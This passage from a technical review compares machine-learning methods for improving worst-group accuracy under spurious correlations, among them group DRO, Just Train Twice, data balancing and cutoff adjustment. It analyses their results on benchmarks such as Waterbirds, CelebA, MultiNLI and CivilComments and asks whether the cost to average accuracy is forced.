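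How well average validation accuracy works as a stopping rule varies across the spurious-correlation benchmarks. In the Waterbirds runs of Sagawa and colleagues, it would correctly select the long run. The margin would be larger with the plain validation average than with the training-weighted one, because half of the Waterbirds validation images have misleading backgrounds. Validation data in practice would rarely contain so many examples that break the spurious correlation. On CelebA, the two runs differ by only 0.2 points in average accuracy, so the rule could easily select either one, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 16 points.

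Under standard training, stopping too early is a larger risk than training too long. When Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose both the epoch and the weight penalty, worst-group test accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. These results are 0.7 to 6.7 points above those at convergence, and each difference is less than two standard errors. Stopping at the best epoch would therefore have improved little on a full-length run, whereas stopping after one epoch would have lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 53 points.

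With class-balanced resampling or reweighting, the larger risk is stopping too late. Average accuracy may not show the collapse in worst-group accuracy. If a network predicts "toxic" less often as training continues, it gets more toxic comments wrong but more non-toxic ones right. Since 89% of the comments are non-toxic, its average accuracy can rise while its worst-group accuracy falls. Worst-class accuracy would be more likely to reveal the decline, and measuring it requires no group labels.

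## Training methods that raise worst-group accuracy and what they cost on average

Stopping standard training at a better point raises worst-group accuracy by only a few points over a full-length run. Changing the weight of each group or example during training can raise it far more. Group DRO, the best-known method of this kind, raises worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points on the four benchmarks and lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Most such methods need group labels for the training data or the validation data used to choose settings. Without these labels, their scores usually fall, sometimes below those of standard training.

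### Group DRO

Standard training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimize the highest loss of any group:

minimize over θ: max over g of L(g, θ)

θ is the network's parameters, and L(g, θ) is the average training loss on group g. Calculating L(g, θ) requires a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels in the validation data to choose settings. The trained network needs no group labels because its only input is the image or text.

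An equivalent form gives each group a weight q(g), where the weights are never negative and add up to 1:

minimize over θ: max over q of the sum of q(g) × L(g, θ)

For any fixed network, this sum is largest when the group with the highest loss has all the weight, so the two forms have the same solution. The weighted form is easier to optimize because the weights can change gradually. Each training step has three parts:

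1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.1 and 1.1, and η is 0.01. After 100 updates of each weight, the group with the higher loss has 73% of the total weight. As the network improves on that group, the group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

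Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their version shifts the weights gradually, and they prove that its worst-group loss approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/√T over T steps if the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. Neural networks do not meet this condition, so the proof does not cover the experiments. Training with the gradual version takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

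### Why group DRO needs regularization

A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has nearly zero training loss on every group. Both the average and worst-group losses are already minimized, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. Any remaining weakness on the worst group comes from poor generalization to new examples, which the training loss does not measure.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularization, either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping, to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The table shows their group DRO results in percent.

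| Benchmark | Regularization | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | strong penalty | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | early stopping | 93.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.7 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | strong penalty | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| | early stopping | 91.8 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.0 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
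| | early stopping | 81.4 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, group DRO is no better than standard training on CelebA and MultiNLI. The paper describes the same failure on all three benchmarks, but on Waterbirds group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training, and almost the same average accuracy. Two networks with zero training loss can use different features, so group DRO may have learned more about the birds before it fitted the last examples.

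Stronger regularization closes most of the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, a strong penalty shrank it from 59 points to 7. For BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, and only early stopping did.

Within each benchmark, average accuracy falls whenever worst-group accuracy rises. On Waterbirds, regularization causes most of this drop. Standard training with the same strong penalty averages 95.7%, and group DRO does better on both average and worst-group accuracy. When both methods use early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy is only 0.6 points lower. On CelebA, group DRO's average accuracy is 2 to 3 points lower than that of standard training with the same regularization.

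### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularized network generalizes less well on small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that estimates this gap:

minimize over θ: max over g of [L(g, θ) + C/√n(g)]

Here n(g) is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The loss on waterbirds on land must therefore be about 0.23 lower than the loss on landbirds on land for the two adjusted losses to be equal. In standard training the same term would have no effect, because adding a constant to an average does not change which network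 minimizes it.

With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points and lowered the average by 0.1 points.

### Group DRO and upweighting

Upweighting is a simpler way to use group labels, sampling each group equally often throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with standard training and group DRO, choosing the penalty, stopping point and group adjustment based on worst-group validation accuracy. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

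| Benchmark | Standard training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, most of the gain in worst-group accuracy comes with little loss in average accuracy. Compared with standard training, group DRO with the strong penalty and no group adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 21 points, to 84.6%, and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, to 96.6%. The next 7-point gain in worst-group accuracy lowered average accuracy by another 3 points.

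Upweighting comes close to group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. Its lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 2 to 3 points. On MultiNLI, upweighting lowers both average and worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points, but only the drop in average accuracy is well beyond sampling error.

Upweighting on MultiNLI draws each entailment pair with a negation word 44 times as often as each entailment pair without one. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasizes the rare group to the detriment of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it lowers a group's relative weight once the network does well on it.

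For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that there is always a fixed set of weights for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted average loss. They show that this can fail for non-convex losses, using an example with two data points. The lowest possible worst-case loss in the example is 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss gives a loss of 1.0 on one of the points for any choice of weights. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

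### Just Train Twice

Labeling the group of every training example is expensive. For CivilComments, it means recording every identity that each comment mentions. Liu and colleagues designed Just Train Twice to need group labels only in the validation data, where they serve to choose the settings. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with the standard method for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies, called the error set.
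3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set several times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on this set with the standard method.

Liu and colleagues also test two other methods that use no group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimizes the loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, reselecting them at every step. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased, and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased one. Liu and colleagues chose the settings of all these methods by worst-group validation accuracy. The CivilComments scores use the 16 overlapping groups, and each cell again gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

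| Benchmark | Standard training | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

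Across the four benchmarks, Just Train Twice raises worst-group accuracy by a mean of 16.2 points and lowers average accuracy by 4.2, while group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 20.7 and lowers average accuracy by 2.8. Having fewer group labels thus leads to a smaller worst-group gain and a larger average loss. The exception is CivilComments, where Just Train Twice comes within a point of group DRO on the worst group and has a higher average, possibly because group DRO had to train on the four coarse groups instead of the 16 used for scoring.

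The larger drop in average accuracy makes sense given what the error set contains. On Waterbirds, the set includes 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they make up only 19.1% of it. The published rates imply a set of about 257 images, including 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water and 136 waterbirds on water. More than half of the set is therefore from a majority group, where the background matches the label. Waterbirds are the rarer label, so the early network often misclassifies them even on water.

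When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from Just Train Twice's error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method works partly by balancing the labels. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when they replaced every image in the error set with another from the same group. The mix of groups therefore matters much more than the particular images.

Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues recalculated it every 10 epochs from the second network's mistakes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 77.1%. CVaR DRO constantly reselects its examples, which may explain its weaker results. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its selected examples varied between 1% and 10%.

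Just Train Twice depends on the validation labels. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Labels for a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, were enough to keep worst-group accuracy at 86.9%, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%.

### Simple balancing

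Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simply balancing the data would work as well as these specialized methods. They balanced either the labels or the groups, either by drawing each equally often or by removing data until all were the same size. Drawing groups equally often is the same as upweighting. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column shows the mean over the four benchmarks when settings are chosen by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels in the validation data.

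| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Labels drawn equally often | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Labels cut to equal size | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
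| Groups drawn equally often | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

With validation labels, discarding training examples until the groups are equal in size comes within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, even though it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. An epoch takes 5 minutes instead of 39. The method also depends least on regularization, losing 1.5 points with weak penalties and no early stopping, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for sampling groups equally often.

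Group DRO keeps a clear lead only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there because few of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest discards 96% of the training data, although the shortcut affects only 7% of it.

Standard training does much better here than in earlier papers. On CelebA it outperforms Just Train Twice, reaching 79.7% worst-group accuracy compared with 47.2% in the paper by Liu and colleagues. Much of the published advantage of Just Train Twice may therefore come from a narrower search over settings for standard training. The best CelebA setting used a strong weight penalty, but the penalty can't fully explain the improvement, because Sagawa and colleagues measured only 37.8% with a penalty of the same strength.

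The last column is a direct test of the accuracy-on-the-line claim. Choosing a model by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the training method. The loss would be small if worst-group accuracy reliably rose with average accuracy among the trained models. It is 15.6 points for standard training, so the problem is not limited to methods that deliberately favor small groups.

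Idrissi and colleagues do not report average test accuracy, so their results do not show how much balancing lowers it. In the earlier experiments on model size, removing data to make the CelebA groups equal in size lowered a large network's average accuracy by about 6 points compared with standard training.

### How far scores fall without group labels

Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods with and without group labels. When group labels were available for both training and validation, they chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which makes those scores slightly optimistic. Without group labels, they used worst-class accuracy on the validation set, and group DRO treated each class as a group. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

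| Benchmark | Method | With group labels | Without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 84.1 / 69.1 | 84.1 / 69.1 |
| | Just Train Twice | 88.8 / 72.0 | 88.9 / 71.2 |
| | Group DRO | 88.8 / 78.6 | 86.9 / 73.1 |
| CelebA | Standard training | 95.1 / 62.6 | 95.0 / 57.6 |
| | Just Train Twice | 90.4 / 70.0 | 95.9 / 48.3 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 / 89.0 | 94.4 / 68.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard training | 80.9 / 66.8 | 81.0 / 66.4 |
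| | Just Train Twice | 80.9 / 69.1 | 81.4 / 65.1 |
| | Group DRO | 81.1 / 76.0 | 81.1 / 64.1 |
| CivilComments | Standard training | 85.4 / 63.7 | 85.4 / 63.2 |
| | Just Train Twice | 83.3 / 64.3 | 79.0 / 51.0 |
| | Group DRO | 81.8 / 70.6 | 81.2 / 61.5 |

Without group labels, group DRO loses 5.5 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 9.1 on CivilComments, 11.9 on MultiNLI and 20.7 on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy then falls below that of standard training on CivilComments and on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced.

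On CelebA, removing the group labels raises the average accuracy of both specialized methods and lowers their worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, it lowers both. The Waterbirds averages are plain test-set averages, so group DRO appears to improve the average there, whereas Sagawa and colleagues report that it lowers the average.

Group labels on the training data and on the validation data each help raise worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, reweighting by group reached 89.7% on the worst group with both sets labeled. With group labels only on the validation data, the method could reweight only by hair color and reached 81.5%, and with no group labels it reached 69.6%. Last-layer retraining also depends on group labels, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 90.4% to 73.7% when it can balance only the class labels.

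### Newer methods

The scores from 2019 and 2021 still serve as baselines, but later methods have improved on them. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists results for several methods that use group labels. Progressive data expansion (PDE) starts training on a small group-balanced set and adds the remaining data in stages, and a later version adds a penalty on the network's features. Controllable prompt tuning (CPT) trains only a small number of added parameters, using updates intended to help all groups. The table compares these results with the standard-training scores of Liu and colleagues and the original group DRO scores, with average accuracy listed first.

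| Method | Year | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2021 | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 |
| Group DRO | 2019 | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| PDE | 2023 | 92.4 / 90.3 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| CPT | 2024 | 96.3 / 93.5 | 93.2 / 92.0 |
| PDE with feature penalty | 2025 | 91.6 / 90.4 | 92.4 / 91.4 |

CPT reduces the loss in average accuracy on Waterbirds from 3.8 points to 1.0 and does slightly better on the worst group. On CelebA, it reduces the loss only from 2.7 points to 2.4. Both versions of PDE lose more average accuracy than group DRO on both benchmarks, so newer methods have not consistently reduced the loss. The Waterbirds comparison assumes that all the averages weight the groups in the same way, which is uncertain because the table combines results from several papers.

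There is also little room left to trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, CPT's average and worst-group accuracies are only 1.2 points apart. A method that reached 95% on the worst group would also average at least 95%, which is close to what standard training achieves.

Baseline scores vary more than many of the reported improvements. The original worst-group accuracy for group DRO on Waterbirds is 91.4%, but *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing* lists it as 86.5%, and Yang and colleagues measured 78.6%. Copying scores from earlier papers can also introduce errors. One table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) swaps group DRO's original scores for MultiNLI and CivilComments.

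Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the need for group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, which uses group labels only in the validation data and trains only one network. POTER builds a target set from the validation examples, giving minority groups most of the weight. Separately for each label, it then matches the training data to this target so that the total squared distance between the pretrained features of matched examples is as small as possible. Each training example receives a score f that measures how much this total would rise if the example counted for more. Its training weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), so a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal.

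POTER addresses a weakness of Just Train Twice, which also collects mislabeled examples in its error set and then repeats them. A landbird mislabeled as a waterbird would usually lie far from the real waterbirds in the target set, so POTER would give it a low weight. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, with and without label noise.

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses no group labels. It sorts the training images of each label into clusters by their CLIP features and adapts an image generator to produce new images of each cluster. It generates as many images as the original training set contains, mostly from rare clusters, and trains a network on the combined data. It then refits the network's last layer on generated images, with similar clusters merged into groups that count equally. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA,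 only 2 to 3 points below the original group DRO scores.

The information that group labels would otherwise provide comes largely from CLIP. On CelebA, the clusters were 98.2% pure, so they separated men from women almost completely. This approach works when a pretrained model already represents the spurious attribute clearly, but it may fail if the model represents it only weakly.

Methods that cannot retrain the network have far fewer ways to improve it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) changes how a finished network uses its features at prediction time, without group labels or new training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, with a small ResNet-18, and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. The CelebA result is well below the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues reached with standard training, using group-labeled validation data to choose the settings.

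## Whether the trade-off is forced

Methods that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, presents this as a general problem with existing methods. Part of the drop in average accuracy depends on how researchers weight the groups in the average. Another part is a real trade-off, because a spurious attribute can be useful evidence when the core feature is hard to detect. The rest depends on the cutoff at which a model switches from one label to the other, which researchers can change without retraining the model.

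### The cost under different weights

In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) ran several methods, all with a ResNet-50, and calculated two averages for each. The table gives the results in percent. The second row is the standard network with a different cutoff.

| Method | Waterbirds: training-weighted | Waterbirds: group-balanced | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: training-weighted | CelebA: group-balanced | CelebA: worst group |
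|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 95.3 | 81.2 | 44.9 |
| Standard, cutoff moved | 98.0 | 88.6 | 77.1 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.1 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 79.7 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 92.0 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 88.8 | 84.5 |
| Group DRO | 93.0 | 91.7 | 89.9 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 88.2 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowers the training-weighted average by about 5 points but raises the group-balanced average by 3.6 points. Both averages are computed from the same networks, so the opposite results are due only to how the groups are weighted, as with the two invented models earlier.

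The 5-point loss applies if future photographs have the same mix of groups as the training data. CelebA's training and test mixes are nearly the same, so group DRO's 2.7-point loss there would also show up in plain test accuracy.

### Why the most accurate rule uses the background

Bayes' rule gives the best prediction for a bird that is hard to identify:

odds of a waterbird = R × (waterbirds per landbird on that background)

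R is how many times more likely the bird's appearance is for a waterbird than for a landbird. The formula assumes that, among birds with the same label, appearance doesn't depend on the background. This is reasonable for Waterbirds because researchers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds.

Take a blurred bird with R = 4, so that its shape moderately favors "waterbird". The right answer depends on the mix of groups from which the image comes:

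| Mix of groups | Background | Waterbirds per landbird | Probability of a waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | land | 0.016 | 6% |
| Training set | water | 5.7 | 96% |
| Test set | either | 0.28 | 53% |
| Equal groups | either | 1 | 80% |

A classifier that ignored the background would have to use the overall training ratio of 0.30 waterbirds per landbird. It would assign "waterbird" a probability of 55% and predict that label. That prediction is wrong for 94% of blurred birds on land in the training mix.

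The background matters only for unclear birds, though. With the training mix, the best rule that uses the background predicts "waterbird" when R is above 62 on land or above 0.17 on water. The best rule that ignores the background uses a cutoff of 3.3 for both. The two rules disagree only when R is between 3.3 and 62 on land or between 0.17 and 3.3 on water. If every bird is clear enough that R falls outside these ranges, ignoring the background does not lower average accuracy.

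A simple model shows how quickly the cost shrinks. Suppose that a network reads the background perfectly and reduces the bird to one score, with mean m for waterbirds, mean −m for landbirds and normal noise with standard deviation 1. The rule with the best worst-group accuracy puts the cutoff at zero and gets the same share, Φ(m), of every group right. The rule with the best average moves the cutoff up on land and down on water. Using the training shares of Waterbirds, the two rules compare as follows, in percent:

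| m | Equal rule: every group | Best-average rule: average | Best-average rule: worst group | Average lost by the equal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 96.5 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 0.1 |

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument with medical tests. If a disease is rare among patients with a certain background, it can remain improbable even after a good test comes back positive, and a doctor who ignored the background would make more mistakes. The paper's chest X-ray data shows that this case is realistic, because the core feature, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), is harder to detect than the patient's sex. A linear classifier on the image features reached an AUC of 0.973 for sex but only 0.861 for effusion.

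Kirichenko and colleagues found a small loss of this kind on ordinary photographs. They refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of original images and images with random backgrounds, and accuracy on the original images fell slightly. They attribute the drop to the backgrounds being relevant to the class.

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with every value of the feature. The feature on its own then gives no information about the label, so Bayes' rule cannot explain the loss as it does for the blurred bird. They trace the loss to the solutions that models with more parameters than training examples tend to find. They also show that another training procedure, robust self-training, can remove the feature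 without affecting overall accuracy, so this part of the loss is avoidable.

### Moving the cutoff of a fixed model

A classifier normally picks the label with the highest score. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, first multiply each label's score by a factor and then pick the highest. This needs no further training. Each set of factors gives one pair of average and worst-group accuracy, so trying many sets traces a curve for a single network.

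If the scores are probabilities, multiplying a score by a factor is the same as adding a constant to its logarithm. Wei and colleagues prove that the best factor for a label is the weight the user wants it to have, divided by its share of the training data. On CelebA, 14.9% of the training images show blond people, so giving both labels equal weight means answering "blond" whenever its probability is above 14.9%, instead of 50%.

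The group accuracies that Liu and colleagues published for standard training on CelebA allow a rough estimate of the whole curve. The estimate assumes that scores in every group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The constant is in units of that standard deviation, and the other figures are percentages.

| Constant added toward "blond" | Average | Not blond, female | Blond, male |
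|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 | 92.6 | 87.6 | 66.6 |
| 0.86 | 87.9 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| 1.2 | 81.2 | 67.5 | 87.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 31 points without any change in the network's features or its use of gender. Past the third row, non-blond women become the worst group, and both average and worst-group accuracy fall. Lowering the cutoff also produces more false "blond" predictions, the loss of precision that Yang and colleagues observed.

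The same calculation for Waterbirds gives almost no improvement. The two groups with the lowest accuracy, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, have almost equal accuracy and different labels. Any constant that raises accuracy on one lowers it on the other, so worst-group accuracy cannot get above about 73%.

Some of the published progress may be only movement along such a curve. An earlier version of the scaling work, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, argues that the gains of existing methods "mainly come from trade-offs at the expense of average accuracy" and reports that standard training with scaling matches or outperforms recent methods. The results of Wei and colleagues support this for one method on one benchmark. On CelebA, moving the standard network's cutoff gives the same worst-group accuracy as Just Train Twice, within the variation between runs, and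 average accuracy 2.9 points higher.

The claim is too strong for group DRO. Moving the standard network's cutoff reproduces 80% of group DRO's worst-group gain on CelebA and 34% on Waterbirds. Even the 80% figure overstates how closely the cutoff matches group DRO, because group DRO's average accuracy on CelebA is also 1.9 points higher. Group DRO therefore reaches a combination of worst-group and average accuracy that the standard network did not reach with the tested cutoff, so part of its gain must come from a change in how the network uses its features.

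To compare whole curves instead of single points, Seo and Han use a measure called robust coverage. For each required level c of average accuracy, it takes the best worst-group accuracy that any scaling factor s can reach, and it averages these values over all levels:

robust coverage = ∫ from 0 to 1 of max over s of {worst-group accuracy(s), where average accuracy(s) ≥ c} dc

A method can no longer score well just by choosing a favorable point on its curve. But the measure weights every required average from 0% to 100% equally, including levels nobody would accept. On the estimated CelebA curve above, the best worst-group accuracy is the same for every required average up to 87.9%, and that range accounts for about nine tenths of the coverage. Two methods that differ only between 90% and 96% average accuracy, the range where most users would choose to operate, would have similar scores.

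On Waterbirds, a separate cutoff for each background can correct predictions that one constant per label cannot. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, used validation data to set a cutoff for each attribute value and found the result competitive with methods that change the training. This correction requires the attribute of every new input. Seo and Han avoid that requirement by adapting the factors to each input, aiming to improve worst-group and average accuracy at once.

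### Adapting one model to the mix it meets

If the best rule depends on the mix of groups, a model could estimate the mix and adjust. Sun and colleagues call their version test-time label-shift adaptation. It has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the label and the attribute together, for example "waterbird on land", with a correction for the unequal group sizes.
2. Use validation data to calibrate its probabilities, so that its confidence matches its accuracy.
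3. Estimate the group shares in a batch of unlabeled test data. Start with the training shares, multiply each group's probability by its estimated share divided by its training share, and rescale. The mean of these probabilities over the batch is the new estimate. Repeat until it settles.
4. Apply the final correction to each input and add up the probabilities of the groups that have the same label.

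The 21 test sets of colored digits ranged from a perfect link between color and label to a completely reversed one. The standard network got steadily worse as the link weakened and then reversed, while networks trained to ignore color did about equally well on every test set. The adapted network matched them where color and label were unrelated and did better everywhere else, because a model adapted to the link can use color to predict the label even when the link is reversed. The chest X-ray results followed the same pattern.

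The next table shows percent accuracy on the four benchmarks, first average and then worst-group. The averages are over the test set, and the CivilComments results use the four-group version.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Group DRO | Groups cut to equal size | Label-shift approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 88.9 | 95.2 / 88.4 |
| CelebA | 95.9 / 80.8 | 94.7 / 87.4 | 93.4 / 87.1 | 95.6 / 84.7 |
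| MultiNLI | 82.7 / 68.6 | 81.2 / 76.8 | 72.2 / 67.9 | 82.6 / 76.3 |
| CivilComments | 88.0 / 68.2 | 84.5 / 79.7 | 79.6 / 76.6 | 85.0 / 79.3 |

The two figures in each cell come from separately tuned classifiers, because Sun and colleagues tuned every method once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy. Without steps 3 and 4, their own network treats all groups as equally common, and the worst-group figure comes from this version. The average figure comes from the adapted network. The results show that one training method can achieve either goal with little loss of accuracy on three of the benchmarks, but they do not show that a single classifier can achieve both on the same data.

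If the test data keeps the training correlation, the adapted model will use the spurious attribute and misclassify people in minority groups, such as blond men, more often than a rule that treats the groups equally. The method also needs group labels for training, and it assumes that only the mix of groups changes, so that waterbirds on land, for example, look the same in the new data as in the old.

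On CivilComments, the adapted network's average accuracy is 3 points below that of standard training. This loss does not follow from Bayes' rule, since the adapted network can use the identity mention too. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to standard training having learned features that suit the largest group.

### Whether better features move the whole curve

In the one-score model above, raising m from 1 to 2 improves both accuracies under either rule, so the whole curve moves outward. Real networks with stronger pretraining show the same movement. On MultiNLI, the DeBERTa-Large model that Izmailov and colleagues trained with the standard method, without group labels, beats BERT with group DRO by 8.8 points in average accuracy and 3.5 points in worst-group accuracy.

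For the image benchmarks, Izmailov and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, but average accuracy cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy. Their retrained ConvNext Large reaches 97.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds, so its average is at least 97.2%. A ResNet-50 with standard training averages 97% to 98%. The ConvNext's average is therefore at most about one point lower, while its worst-group accuracy is more than 20 points higher.

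On CelebA, the retrained ConvNext has a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, so its average is at least that high, but the best average from standard training is 96.2%. Better features have improved the trade-off here but may not have eliminated it. Menon and colleagues found that larger models can also improve worst-group accuracy once the cutoff or last layer is corrected.

### How much is forced on each benchmark

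The unavoidable loss in average accuracy depends on how much the attribute reveals about the label and on how many inputs remain ambiguous without it. The training counts determine the first, which the table shows as the factor by which the attribute multiplies the odds of the label.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, on water or on land | × 359 |
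| CelebA | blond, women or men | × 15 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, with or without a negation word | × 7.4 |
| CivilComments | toxic, with or without an identity mention | × 2.3 |

Of these benchmarks, Waterbirds has by far the most informative spurious attribute, yet almost none of the loss in average accuracy is forced, because a good network can identify the bird itself. The ConvNext reaches at least 97.2% accuracy on every group, so its average can be at most 2.8 points below perfect. The 4 or 5 points that a ResNet-50 loses mostly reflect its weaker features.

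On MultiNLI, too, little of the trade-off looks forced. Few of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so using negation as a shortcut can add little to average accuracy, and retraining BERT's last layer lowered it by less than a point.

On CelebA, some of the loss in average accuracy is probably forced. Hair color shades gradually from blond to brown, and when a portrait is unclear, the person's gender changes the odds that the hair is blond. For current networks, this forced loss is no more than about 4 points, the gap between the best standard average accuracy and the ConvNext's worst-group accuracy.

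CivilComments is harder to judge. An identity mention changes the odds that a comment is toxic so little that ignoring it should barely lower average accuracy. But only 11% of the comments are toxic, and toxicity is often unclear, so a model that catches more toxic comments will also flag more harmless ones. With present features, much of the 3 to 5 points lost seems to come from this conflict between accuracy on toxic comments and accuracy on harmless ones, which would remain even if the spurious correlation disappeared.

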